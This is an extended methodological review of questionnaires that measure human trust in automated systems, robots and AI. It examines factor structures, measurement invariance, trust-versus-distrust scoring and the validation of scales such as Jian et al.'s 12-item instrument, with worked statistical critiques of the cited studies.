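In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) pointed out that engineers were borrowing ideas from research on human relationships without evidence that trust in a machine is the same concept. In this early study, they compared trust between people, trust in automated systems, and trust in general by asking participants about words instead of trustees.

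Seven graduate students of English or linguistics helped them settle on a list of 96 words. Another 120 people then rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Each person considered only one kind of trust, so answers about machines could not simply repeat answers the same person had just given about people. These five words had the strongest relation to each kind:

| Between people | In automated systems | In general |
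|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Trustworthy | Trustworthy |
| Loyalty | Loyalty | Loyalty |
| Reliability | Reliability | Reliability |
| Honesty | Honour | Honesty |
| Integrity | Familiarity | Honour |

Loyalty is surprising in the middle column because it depends on intentions, which Lee and See later said automation lacks. Honesty and integrity are among the top five words for people but not for machines.

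In the last study, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of 30 of the words. Ten rated them for trust between people, ten for trust between people and machines, and ten for trust in general. A cluster analysis arranged the words in a tree for each kind of trust, with similar words close together. Jian and colleagues compared the order of the words in the trees and found rank correlations of .89 between people and machines, .84 between people and trust in general, and .88 between machines and trust in general. They concluded that people do not think of trust differently for different kinds of relationship.

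These correlations are less impressive than they look. In every tree, the 15 words about distrust come first and the 15 about trust come second. The average rank is 8 in the first half and 23 in the second, so each half lies 7.5 from the overall average. If two trees agreed only on this division and ordered the words at random within each half, we would still expect a rank correlation of

$$\frac{7.5^2}{(30^2-1)/12} = \frac{56.25}{74.92} \approx .75$$

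The denominator is the variance of the ranks from 1 to 30, so correlations of .84 to .89 imply correlations of only about .4 to .6 within the halves. Most of the agreement arises because "cheat" and "honesty" are opposites regardless of the trustee.

A factor analysis of the earlier ratings showed more differences, with six factors for people, eight for machines and nine for trust in general. "Reliability" and "confidence" loaded on the same factor for people but on different ones for machines. "Familiarity" shared a factor with "love" and "friendship" for people but formed its own factor for machines. This makes sense, because the people we are familiar with are often our friends. But at most 40 people rated the words for each kind of trust, which is very few for a factor analysis of 30 words, and Jian and colleagues found the factors hard to interpret.

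The bigger limitation is that nobody in these studies rated a trustee. Someone can believe that honesty matters a great deal for trust in machines and still have no idea how to rate a particular machine's honesty. Similar word ratings show that people use much the same vocabulary for both kinds of trust, but not whether items written with that vocabulary have the same loadings and intercepts for human and AI trustees.

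Jian and colleagues also replaced many of the words when they wrote their own scale for automation. They turned a cluster that included "honesty", "promise", "friendship" and "love" into the item "The system is reliable", and "fidelity" and "loyalty" into "The system is dependable". These changes are sensible, but they remove several of the moral words that had seemed, from the study, to transfer to machines. They kept "integrity" in the item "The system has integrity".

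### The same 47 items about humans and technology

Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) made a much closer comparison in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*. They studied propensity to trust, so their items are about whole classes of trustee, "humans" in one version and "automated technological systems" in the other.

The researchers collected 609 items from 52 questionnaires, about half of them about trust in people and half about trust in technology. They discarded items that measured something other than trust, such as enjoying the use of a system, and four experts rated the rest. This left 47 items: 13 about competence, 9 about benevolence, 10 about integrity and 15 about what the researchers call trusting stance. Trusting stance is a readiness to trust by default and feel good about it. A competence item in the technology version is "Automated technological systems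 are very capable." The final sample was 669 British adults with an average age of about 51, who answered both versions in random order on a five-point scale.

Scholz and colleagues then fitted six models to the answers about humans and, separately, to the answers about technology. The simplest had one factor for all the items, and others had up to four. The best one in both cases was a bi-factor model, in which each answer depends on two factors at once:

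$$y = \nu + \lambda_g\,g + \lambda_f\,f + \varepsilon$$

Here g is a general tendency to trust the class, and f is whatever is specific to one facet, such as benevolence, once g is accounted for. All six models fitted at least acceptably, but the bi-factor model had the best balance of fit and simplicity on two standard indices. The results for the two versions are remarkably alike:

| | Humans | Automated technology |
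|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between facets | .76 | .78 |
| Median loading on the general factor | .58 | .59 |
| Share of common variance due to the general factor | 68% | 66% |
| Cronbach's alpha for all 47 items | .96 | .96 |

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether benevolence and integrity overlap more for machines than for people. The same respondents answered the same items, and the four facets were about as hard to separate for humans as for technology. The result is consistent with the studies of single trustees, which also gave little reason to think most of the overlap is specific to AI.

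Scholz and colleagues also added six items that asked about trust directly, such as "My tendency to trust automated technological systems is high." A one-factor model of these items fitted badly for both technology and humans, and slightly worse for humans (RMSEA = .182, compared with .137 for technology). A researcher who had tested only the technology version might have attributed the poor fit to the change of trustee.

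### Why matching structures are not enough

Because Scholz and colleagues fitted separate models for humans and technology, they did not constrain any loading or intercept to be equal, and they report no test of metric or scalar invariance. Similar median loadings do not show that each item's loading is similar for both trustees. For example, three items could have loadings of .4, .6 and .8 for humans and .8, .6 and .4 for technology. The median would be .6 for both, but a one-unit increase in trust would raise the first item's score twice as much for technology as for humans, and the third item's score half as much.

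The intercepts are a greater worry, since nothing in the table depends on them.

The fact that a bi-factor model fit best for both human and AI trustees is also not very strong evidence that trust has the same structure in both cases. Bi-factor models are flexible and often fit better than other models, even when a different structure produced the data. At most, the results informally suggest configural invariance.

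The general factors for trust in humans and trust in technology correlated at .45, and the facets correlated across the two classes at a median of about .36. People who trust other people more therefore tend to trust technology more, but the relationship is only moderate. The correlations show that people hold two different attitudes. They leave open whether the items measure both attitudes on the same scale (measurement invariance), because an instrument can work the same way on two groups whose scores are only weakly correlated, as a tape measure does with the heights of husbands and wives.

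### Items that people answer but call unanswerable

In a later session, Scholz and colleagues asked participants whether they felt able to answer the benevolence and integrity items properly for technology. Participants did not consider about 35 per cent of the items answerable. This figure seems to be an average over people and items, since Scholz and colleagues compare it with the rejection rates of Chita-Tegmark and colleagues. Only 6 of the 19 items passed the threshold of 75 per cent of participants considering them answerable.

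When Scholz and colleagues repeated their analyses of trust and its correlates with only the answerable items, every conclusion stayed the same. Responses to the doubtful items had been much like responses to the answerable ones. Scholz and colleagues infer that people can judge the benevolence and integrity of technology. They suggest that people ascribe character to machines automatically and deny it only when a direct question makes them reflect.

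Participants' general opinion of technology would explain these results equally well. A participant who has no view on whether automated systems are honest, but has to choose a number, may choose one that matches that general opinion. The item will then correlate with all the others, and dropping it will make little difference to a total score that mostly reflects the same opinion. People also gave orderly answers to questions about the nonsense word "gavagai". Stable results show that the doubtful items do little harm to a general trust score, but they don't show that the items measure beliefs about character.

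Ratings collected after particular events could help distinguish the two explanations. If participants judge the integrity of technology, news that a company had programmed its cars to cheat in emissions tests should lower their integrity ratings more than their competence ratings, whereas if they answer from a general opinion, all the ratings should fall together.

The 35 per cent also lacks a baseline, because Scholz and colleagues did not ask whether the same items were answerable for humans. "Humans are honest" is a strange statement to rate, since some are and some aren't. A participant might reject the technology version because they think machines have no character, or because they think technologies vary too much to share one, which is also a reason to reject the human version.

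Scholz and colleagues advise against the "not applicable" option that Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend, because missing answers make many statistical methods hard to use. They instead asked participants afterwards whether the items could be answered. This is a reasonable compromise that keeps the data complete and still measures how many people object to each item. Asking the question about both the human and the AI would be more informative.

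### Different personalities behind the two kinds of trust

If both versions of a scale measure the same kind of attitude, we might expect them to relate to personality traits in similar ways. Scholz and colleagues compared how the two versions relate to the traits in a six-trait personality model and to some other traits, using 14-item short forms of their scales.

Agreeable and extraverted people trusted both humans and technology more, and people inclined to pursue their own advantage at others' expense trusted both less. These correlations were weaker for technology. Honesty-humility, the tendency to be fair and genuine with others, correlated only with trust in humans, while enthusiasm for technology correlated only with trust in technology.

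Scholz and colleagues had predicted most of this pattern. Earlier theorists proposed that people judge strangers partly by projection, so an honest person assumes that others are honest too. People have less reason to project their own honesty onto a navigation system. The exception was emotionality, a trait that includes fear and anxiety. It was more strongly related to trust in humans and had no significant relation to trust in technology, whereas Scholz and colleagues had predicted that it would lower both about equally, because trust involves risk whoever the trustee is.

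These differences could mean that the scales measure different constructs, or that people form the same kind of belief from different evidence. For example, I can learn that a bridge is strong from an inspection report and that a rope is strong by pulling on it, and "strong" means the same thing in both cases. Personality correlates alone can't show which explanation is right. Because these correlates concern the overall score, they also don't show whether projection affects beliefs about integrity in particular, where the theory would most clearly predict it.

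To look at behaviour, Scholz and colleagues also asked participants to imagine playing a trust game, once with a stranger and once with an unfamiliar robot. Participants had £10 and decided how much to send to the other player. The sum would triple, and the other player could then return some of it or none. Trust in humans should have been the better predictor of the money sent to the stranger, and trust in technology of the money sent to the robot. Both kinds of trust predicted the sums, but neither was the better predictor for its own trustee.

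This result is hard to explain if the two scales measure trust in two different classes of trustee. Scholz and colleagues attribute it to the game, which had no real partner and gave participants little to help them imagine one. That is plausible, since trust in technology predicted ratings of two robots shown in short videos better than trust in humans did. But they measured those ratings with the scale by Jian and colleagues, which partly overlaps with the propensity items, so some of the advantage may come from asking similar questions about technology twice.

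Even a perfect invariance result for these scales would apply only to propensity to trust. Ratings of a particular assistant would need separate evidence of invariance. Someone asked about "automated technological systems" may think of autopilots, lawnmowers and chatbots at once, and in some way average their views of them. The same person may think machines are generally honest but that one assistant often lies.

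### A colleague labelled as AI

Experiments with specific trustees have mostly compared average scores. For example, Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked 127 people to imagine working in a publisher's team that was planning a book tour. The team's data analyst had to leave, and participants read a profile of the replacement. The profile described the replacement as a "data analyst AI agent" for 59 participants and as a "data analyst" for the other 68, but was otherwise the same.

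Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness 3.75 and the human's 4.02 on a five-point scale, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. The trustworthiness items came from research on virtual teams. Two reverse-scored items reduced the scale's reliability, so Georganta and Ulfert dropped them and kept six. They averaged these six into a single score and did not score ability, benevolence and integrity separately.

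If participants rated just two of the six items 0.8 points lower because the wording seemed odd for software, that would be enough to produce this gap. Item means for each condition would help check this, but the article reports only scale means and the t-tests comparing them.

In a second article, *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) had students actually work together by text chat. In the first experiment, 247 pairs, each with a designer and a software developer, designed a fitness app. In some pairs, the designer believed that the developer was an AI, but a fellow student was playing the part. All the developers wrote their messages under the same rules, which they had practised beforehand and which included sticking to the facts and avoiding emotions. This makes it a good design for isolating the effect of the AI label.

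A second experiment used 106 teams of three, with one supposed AI and two humans or with three humans. Both articles measured affective and cognitive trust with items by McAllister, which gives a rare chance to see whether the same items behave consistently. The table shows the average ratings of the AI and of its human counterpart:

| Experiment | Affective trust: AI / human | Cognitive trust: AI / human |
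|---|---|---|
| Imagined colleague | 3.58 / 4.02 (significant) | 4.24 / 4.28 |
| Teams of two | 3.40 / 3.51 | 3.95 / 4.25 (significant) |
| Teams of three | 3.21 / 3.44 | 3.93 / 3.95 |

In the imagined team, Georganta and Ulfert found less affective trust in the AI than in a human teammate, and no significant difference in cognitive trust. They concluded that people can trust an AI rationally but find it harder to trust it emotionally. In the teams of two, the pattern reversed. They suggested that people may hold an AI to higher standards and feel disappointed when it falls short.

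One affective item is about being able to talk freely to the team member, who "will want to listen". If the word "want" simply lowered people's answers for any AI, the same bias should have appeared in all three experiments. It may have, since the AI scored lower on affective trust every time, but the gap varied from 0.11 to 0.44, which a fixed reluctance to use such words about software cannot explain on its own. The experiments must also have differed in what people believed, in how the tasks affected them or in the version of the scale, since the imagined-colleague study used only three items for each kind of trust. Some of the variation may also be chance, because the samples were small. The three-person experiment in particular would probably have missed any difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

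### Lower ratings without an AI trustee

In a structural model of the two-person teams, perceived trustworthiness was about 0.19 points lower when the designer believed the developer was an AI (p = .03). The article's table of simple correlations doesn't fit this model. The table gives a correlation of .01 between type of team and trustworthiness, but a gap of 0.19 would imply about −.12. Trustworthiness and similarity also each correlate only weakly with later interpersonal trust in the table (about .3), although in the model these two variables and the type of team explain 64 per cent of the variance in interpersonal trust. The table may contain mislabelled ratings from before the pairs started work, since its mean for trustworthiness (3.26) is very close to the mean for the three-person teams before they began (3.23).

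The developers' ratings matter more for interpretation. In both conditions, every developer knew their partner was a human designer. Developers who were playing an AI still rated their partner's trustworthiness lower on average (3.90) than developers who appeared as themselves (4.10). Those playing an AI also felt less similar to their partner and reported less affective and cognitive trust.

A gap of 0.20 therefore appeared even though the trustee was human in both conditions, and it was about as large as the gap in the designers' ratings of the supposed AI. It can't have arisen because items about character don't suit an AI, since the trustee was a person. Perhaps students who were pretending to be software enjoyed the task less, wrote more stiffly or got colder replies, and both partners then rated the collaboration lower. The designers' gap could have the same cause. If so, it reflects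 a worse conversation, and the effect of any doubts specific to an AI's trustworthiness may be smaller than 0.19 or absent.

Georganta and Ulfert ran a confirmatory factor analysis for the two-person teams, with the eight trustworthiness items on a single factor. They pooled the ratings of humans and of supposed AIs, so the analysis could not show whether the structure fitted both sets of ratings equally well. They describe the fit of their preferred model as good, but its CFI of .911 and RMSEA of .073 miss the thresholds of .95 and .05 that they cite. The degrees of freedom also correspond to 32 items, but the questionnaires they describe for this model have only 24 in total after they removed one poor item, so it is unclear exactly which items they analysed.

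### A robot partner that breaks a promise

Alarcon and colleagues (2022) used Mayer and Davis's 17 items to score ability, benevolence and integrity separately in a money game. Each of 44 participants started with $50 in real money and could lend between $1 and $13 in each of five rounds to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot. The partner ran through a virtual maze to collect boxes worth money and then decided how much to pay back. The researchers had recorded all the partner's moves in advance.

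In rounds three and four the partner let the participant down in one of three ways, each aimed at one of the three beliefs:

| Belief | What the partner did |
|---|---|
| Ability | Ran into buildings and searched areas with no boxes |
| Benevolence | Collected mainly red boxes, which earned money for the partner alone |
| Integrity | Collected boxes normally but paid back less than promised |

The repayment was the same in all three cases, so only the reason for it differed. Comparing these cases is a stronger test of the subscales than correlating them. If the items measure three beliefs, each kind of failure should weaken the corresponding belief more than the other two.

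Only ability ratings responded to a specific kind of failure, falling furthest when the partner performed badly. Benevolence and integrity ratings fell by similar amounts whatever the partner had done wrong. This pattern appeared with human and robot partners combined, which is another sign that people have trouble separating benevolence from integrity in general.

The type of partner made no significant difference to any of the three beliefs. Alarcon and colleagues take this as support for the view that people treat computers as social actors, but they also say the sample was too small. With about 22 people per partner, the study would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations, and the gaps Georganta and Ulfert found were less than half a standard deviation.

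The partners also differed in how present they were. The robot sat on the participant's desk, moving and talking, while the human partner left for another room after an introduction. If both had been equally present, the human might have scored higher. The equal scores could therefore hide a real difference between trustees, just as biased items can.

Participants rated the human higher on integrity than the robot when the partner performed badly, but rated the robot higher when the partner broke its promise. This result just missed significance, but it is worth following up. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people expect a robot to perform without errors and do not think it capable of betrayal.

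If this pattern is real, it is a more serious problem for the integrity subscale than a difference in means would be. Bad performance would lower a robot's integrity score, while a broken promise would lower a person's. The subscale would then measure something like proper functioning in robots and good faith in people. But each combination of partner and failure had only about seven participants, so the pattern may well be due to chance. A larger study could test whether a robot's integrity ratings depend more on its mistakes than on its broken promises.

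Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions*, again used a trust game with three kinds of failure. This time they found differences between human and robot partners on all three beliefs. They concluded that people's biases towards robots may extend beyond performance, the focus of most earlier research.

### When beliefs and behaviour disagree

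In the model of Mayer and colleagues, people should take fewer risks with a trustee they find less trustworthy. Three of these experiments measured both beliefs about trustworthiness and some form of trusting behaviour, but none found that both differed between human and AI trustees.

| Experiment | Trustworthiness beliefs | Trusting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Georganta and Ulfert, imagined colleague | Lower for the AI | No difference |
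| Alarcon and colleagues, 2022 | No difference | More money lent to the robot after the failures |
| Alarcon and colleagues, 2023 | Different on all three | No difference |

A biased scale could produce this pattern. The wording of the items could lower an AI's score without affecting behaviour, as in the first row, or hide a real difference in beliefs, as in the second row.

More ordinary explanations are possible, however. In the imagined-colleague study, "behaviour" meant choosing how the team should divide its tasks and react to a change of plan. Participants averaged only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most had chosen the least trusting options, which left little room for the AI to score lower. In the money game, lending also depends on what people think the partner will do with the money. A person might lend more to a robot, whatever they think of its skill, because a machine seems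 less likely to act out of greed. Alarcon and colleagues also admit that seeing a robot keep some of the profits may have confused participants.

None of the studies above shows whether the items work the same way for both trustees, which is needed to choose between these explanations. Scholz and colleagues fitted separate models, Georganta and Ulfert pooled their two-person teams in one model, and the imagined-colleague study and the 2022 money game compared scale averages without factor analysis. A lower score for an AI in these experiments may mean that participants viewed the AI less favourably, used a few items differently, or both.

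### What an invariance test would need

Scholz and colleagues have made their propensity data public, along with code for a model that combines the two versions. Without the items on trusting stance, each version has 32 items on competence, benevolence and integrity. Because the same people answered both versions, a researcher would use the one-group model, with 64 variables and six factors. Making the loadings equal would add 29 constraints, and making the intercepts equal would add another 29. The researcher could then use the answerability ratings to check whether the items that people considered unanswerable were also the ones with unequal intercepts, which would be a good test of whether people's objections to the items affect their scores.

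Testing whether items measure the same beliefs about a specific AI as about a person requires new data. The 17 items that Alarcon and colleagues used are a natural choice because so much research on human trustees relies on them. In a three-factor model, requiring equal loadings across the human and AI groups would add 14 constraints, and requiring equal intercepts would add 14 more. Forty-four participants are far too few for such a model, and even the 247 designers in the two-person teams would split into groups of only about 120.

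The design of those teams is a good starting point, but it would now be better to have a real assistant write the messages in both conditions and tell half the participants that they were chatting with a person. No student would have to imitate a machine, and the researchers could give every participant the same evidence about the trustee. That evidence should include occasions when the trustee is competent but selfish, or kind but unreliable, so that participants have a reason to judge these qualities separately. The researchers would have to check afterwards who had believed what they were told about their chat partner, and debrief everyone.

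The wording would also have to match, with "my welfare" in both versions. After the questionnaire, participants in both conditions could say which items they had felt able to answer. If a fifth of them felt unable to answer the benevolence items about a person they had met only by text, a similar rate for the assistant would no longer suggest that the difficulty arises because the trustee is an AI.

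## How well the questionnaires built for automation and AI have been validated

Researchers who only want to know how far people trust a machine can use a questionnaire written for automation, robots or AI instead of borrowing one about managers. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) found 62 such questionnaires in a search of 173 experiments. These questionnaires should leave out whatever makes no sense for a machine and rest on evidence about machines, but the most popular one falls short on both.

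### The Jian scale

More than a fifth of those experiments used the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). These are the items, slightly shortened:

| Items 1 to 5 | Items 6 to 12 |
|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | I am confident in it |
| It behaves in an underhanded manner | It provides security |
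| I am suspicious of its intent, action or output | It has integrity |
| I am wary of it | It is dependable |
| Its action will have a harmful outcome | It is reliable |
| | I can trust it |
| | I am familiar with it |

Several of these items could appear in a questionnaire about a colleague. Two concern deception and underhandedness, one mentions integrity, and one mentions intent, which Lee and See thought automation lacked. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, doubt that people can meaningfully say whether a source of AI health advice is underhanded. The item about suspicion also combines three questions, although a respondent can be suspicious of a chatbot's output without suspecting it of any intent. The last item measures familiarity rather than trust, since people can know a system well because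 it has let them down so often.

The items came from Jian and colleagues' comparison of trust words, in which nobody rated an actual machine. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, which assesses questionnaires used in human–robot interaction research, found that the work met 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. Jian and colleagues had explained where their words came from and how they narrowed them down. But they hadn't defined trust, measured the reliability of the finished scale, tested its validity or checked its factor structure in a second analysis. They collected ratings of single words but published full statements, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the statements first.

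The reviewers also remark that the clusters of words behind the items seem to match the clusters for trust between people. If they are right, the standard measure of trust in machines is an interpersonal scale with a new trustee, and later users couldn't see the substitution because it happened before the scale was published. The remark is tentative, and the clusters for people and machines were broadly similar, so the items might have been much the same if they had come from the machine clusters. Still, researchers who choose this scale to avoid borrowing from research on people may be borrowing from it anyway.

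A poor score for the original work doesn't make the items bad, because later researchers can supply the missing tests.

### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues treated the 12 items as one dimension from distrust to trust, so researchers who follow them reverse the answers to the first five items and average all 12. The original reason for using one dimension was a correlation of about −.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, but those were ratings of words. People rated words closely related to trust, such as "loyalty", as having little to do with distrust, which doesn't show that people who trust a given machine more also distrust it less.

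*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and rated both on the 12 items, with "AI" in place of "system". One of the two AIs worked well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered correctly that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one answered that the sky was brown. The good car drove through a city without trouble, while the bad one approached a crossing, apparently without slowing for a pedestrian.

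| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | .887 | .157 | .085 |
| Two factors, trust and distrust | .952 | .103 | .051 |

A one-factor model fits badly and a two-factor model fits much better, so Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers never to combine the items into one score. The two-factor model still doesn't fit closely, with an RMSEA of .103, well above the limit of .06 they had adopted.

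Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70 across all the videos. Much of that comes from the videos themselves, since the bad AIs got both less trust and more distrust than the good ones. We can estimate what is left among people who watched AIs of the same quality. The quality of the AI explained 45 per cent of the variance in trust and 41 per cent of the variance in distrust, so

$$-.70 = -\sqrt{.45 \times .41} + r_w\sqrt{.55 \times .59}$$

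where r_w is the correlation within each level of quality. It comes to about −.47. Among people who had seen equally good (or equally bad) AIs, then, those who reported more trust reported only moderately less distrust.

That could mean that distrust is a separate attitude. Scharowski and colleagues favour this view, drawing on a tradition of research on interpersonal trust that defines distrust as expecting harm and guarding against it, not just lacking trust. A person might have neither attitude when first using a chatbot, or both if they happily let it write poems but check every scientific reference it gives. The second example is less convincing because the user trusts the chatbot with one task and distrusts it with another, which a single dimension could capture if researchers asked about each task separately.

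The other explanation is the wording. All five distrust items are negative statements about the AI and all seven trust items are positive or neutral, so the scale can't separate the content of an item from its direction. Besides the careless reading that may have shaped Sun and colleagues' perceived-risk factor, some respondents choose high numbers whatever the statement. Suppose one person marks 2 for every item and another marks 6. If we reverse the first five answers and average, they score

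$$\frac{5 \times 6 + 7 \times 2}{12} \approx 3.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5 \times 2 + 7 \times 6}{12} \approx 4.3$$

On the two-dimensional view, the first person has hardly formed an opinion and the second is deeply ambivalent, but the single score hides this difference because both people score near the middle. On the other view, they just use the answer scale differently. We can't tell from their answers alone which view is right.

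Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point to how the scores relate to emotion. Trust correlated at .41 with positive feelings and −.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −.17 and .46. If distrust were only the opposite of trust, the two scores' correlations with each kind of feeling should be the same size. However, a general habit of choosing high numbers would also produce this pattern, because it raises every correlation, making positive ones larger and bringing negative ones closer to zero. Razin and Feigh advise care with any factor that only separates negative items from positive ones.

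Trust and distrust scores can both be low for a third reason, which applies only to trustees that might not have motives. A respondent who is sure that software intends nothing might mark 1 for "deceptive" and "underhanded", believing an AI can't be either, and also 1 for "has integrity". If they mark 4 for everything else, their distrust score is 2.8 and their trust score about 3.6. Both are below 4 only because the respondent thinks software can't have a character. A few hundred such respondents in a sample would weaken the negative correlation between trust and distrust, even though they are neither ambivalent nor careless.

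New items could help separate these explanations, such as a negatively worded item unrelated to suspicion ("The AI is unreliable") and a positively worded item about suspicion ("The AI never tries to mislead me"). If the first grouped with the distrust items and the second with the trust items, the factors would reflect wording. For now, Scharowski and colleagues have good evidence against a single factor but much weaker evidence that the second factor is distrust.

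### A friendlier verdict and a three-item version

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports four studies of the same scale and concludes that it is a valid and reliable measure of trust in AI. Its factor analyses largely agree with those of Scharowski and colleagues, although its conclusion seems to contradict theirs. An exploratory analysis with 270 people found two factors, with "I am wary" loading on both, and a confirmatory analysis with another 270 also supported two factors. The researchers acknowledge that the reversed items may have produced the two-factor structure.

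Their favourable verdict rests on different evidence. Participants read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The application performed well or badly in the first study, and showed high or low integrity in the second. The total score was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better version in every comparison. It also predicted whether participants said they would use the application, even after controlling for which version they had read about.

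The researchers defend the single score by its internal consistency, an alpha of .94 in both studies. Alpha can't carry that weight, as we can check with the results of Scharowski and colleagues. Their alphas of .94 for trust and .88 for distrust imply average correlations between items of about .69 and .59. The correlation of −.70 between the two scores implies that a trust item and a reversed distrust item correlated at about .49. Averaged over all 66 pairs of items, that makes .57, and so

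$$\alpha = \frac{12 \times .57}{1 + 11 \times .57} \approx .94$$

The data that clearly rejected a single factor would have produced the same alpha that the other researchers took as a sign of one construct.

The two verdicts are compatible because they are about different uses. A total score can fall when an AI gets worse, and predict what people say they will do, even if it mixes confidence and suspicion. That makes it good enough for finding out whether a failure damaged people's view of the AI, but not whether they lost confidence in it or became suspicious of it. Neither verdict depends on what happens when the trustee is a person, since neither set of studies included a human trustee.

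One hint about that comes from the first two studies, where trust in the AI was mostly unrelated to people's general tendency to trust other people but more consistently related to their tendency to trust machines. However, with about 90 participants per application, a correlation had to exceed about .21 to be significant, so a weak link with the tendency to trust people could easily have gone undetected.

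Twelve items are a lot to answer repeatedly during a task, so the researchers also made a short version. They kept three items that agreed well with the rest of the scale and with participants' intentions. These cover confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and whether the participant can trust it. All three are worded positively, which at least removes the problem of reversed wording.

The short version had an alpha of .97, which with three items means an average correlation of about .92. Razin and Feigh consider an alpha above .95 a sign of redundancy, and these items are nearly the same question. Three items are also too few to test whether they form a single factor, because a one-factor model then has as many parameters as there are variances and covariances to explain, and fits perfectly whatever the data.

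No item about deception or integrity was kept. The researchers suggest that people's trust in AI is therefore mainly about performance, but the selection method favoured this outcome. It favours items that track the total score, and only one of the 12 items names integrity. The only item on a subject will usually be dropped before three or four that overlap, even if its subject is important.

In the last study, 180 people read about an AI assistant with high or low integrity and answered either the full scale or the short one. Scores on both versions were significantly lower for the low-integrity assistant. The short version can therefore detect a moral failure even though it has no moral items, presumably because people who learn that an assistant is unfair also say they can't trust it. But its score drops in the same way after a technical failure, so a researcher who wants to know which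 belief changed needs other items.

### Performance, process and purpose

Other scales follow Lee and See's division of beliefs about automation. Chancey and colleagues made one in 2017 by adapting an older questionnaire about computers. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) used data from previous experiments to compare Chancey's scale with the Jian scale. They used multilevel factor analysis, which suits repeated ratings from the same people because it separates lasting differences between people from changes in each person's answers.

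Trust and distrust emerged as separate factors in the Jian scale, as did performance, process and purpose in the Chancey scale. The two questionnaires were only weakly related, although both are supposed to measure trust in automation. The link should be fairly strong, because the Chancey scale covers beliefs about the system's qualities, and trust comes from such beliefs in the models of both Mayer and colleagues and Lee and See. Some difference would still be natural, since the Jian scale also covers the respondent's own confidence and wariness.

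In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the Jian scale's trust score correlated at .85 with a scale of trust in the particular situation, so its weak relation to the Chancey scale may have more to do with the Chancey scale, or with the tasks in those experiments, than with the Jian scale. Either way, two teams studying the same autopilot, each with a different one of these scales, could reach opposite conclusions about "trust" and both be right. Yamani and colleagues suggest using the scales to measure different characteristics of trust, which is sensible as long as researchers state which characteristic they mean.

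The System Trustworthiness Scale has three factors: performance, purpose and process. The multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis in *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* supported comparing the scale's scores between two tasks, but this result doesn't extend to comparing a system with a human partner.

Running the same test with a human partner would be difficult, especially if the scale closely fits machines. An item about whether an algorithm suits the situation, or whether operators are using a system as its designers intended, has no obvious counterpart for a colleague. Researchers could reword the item, but a difference in its intercept might then come from the new wording.

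### Scales written for AI

Recent scales are even more specific. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (*Human and AI Trust*, 2025) wrote one for medical AI, and Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*) wrote one for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Kopka and colleagues' scale is about a single piece of health advice.

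| Scale | Trustee | Items | Factors | Sample | Invariance tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larasati and colleagues | A medical AI system seen on video | 16 | 8 | 300 online workers | None reported |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | The language model the respondent uses most | 8 | 1 | 752 UK users | Across gender |
| Kopka and colleagues | One piece of AI health advice | 10 | 2 (trust, distrust) | 385 UK adults | None reported |

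The number of factors ranges from one to eight, partly because of which items the researchers included. Larasati and colleagues wrote two items for each of eight qualities, including reliability, technical competence, helpfulness and the credibility of the institution behind the system. Their eight-factor model fitted very well (CFI = .987, RMSEA = .046) and a one-factor model fitted badly (CFI = .836, RMSEA = .138). They didn't report any models with two to seven factors, and several of the eight factors could be nearly the same despite the good fit.

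Helpfulness correlated at .94 with reliability and .87 with technical competence. In the model by McKnight and colleagues, helpfulness replaces benevolence when the trustee is a technology, but both helpfulness items here are about responding effectively to the user's needs. It is therefore unsurprising that people who thought the system worked also thought it helpful. A researcher who used this subscale as the machine equivalent of benevolence would mostly be measuring ability a second time.

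The institutional credibility subscale measures respondents' opinion of the AI's makers separately, as a trust questionnaire for AI probably should. It correlated at .87 with "faith", a readiness to believe the AI when unsure of its result. So even with separate items, respondents' views of the company and the product were hard to distinguish. That may be reasonable for a cancer-detection app, since few users can judge its results and most have little basis for trust other than its maker.

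Larasati and colleagues also asked nine laypeople to explain the items in their own words, a step that would benefit every adapted trust scale. One item said that the AI uses "appropriate methods". Some took this to mean ethical methods, which would make the item about integrity. Others took it to mean a method that gets the job done, which would make it about ability, and others the method a human professional would use. The word stayed in the final scale. The interviews took an hour or two each and revealed an ambiguity that would not have been visible in 300 completed questionnaires and a good CFI.

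Yankouskaya and colleagues based their questionnaire on a framework for testing language models, with one item each for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how far they trust their usual model to do things such as "provide unbiased and fair responses". This wording usefully asks about integrity without mentioning motives, so someone who thinks that a language model has no principles can still say they expect fair answers from it. But a high rating could reflect either a belief that the model is principled or a belief that the company has installed good filters.

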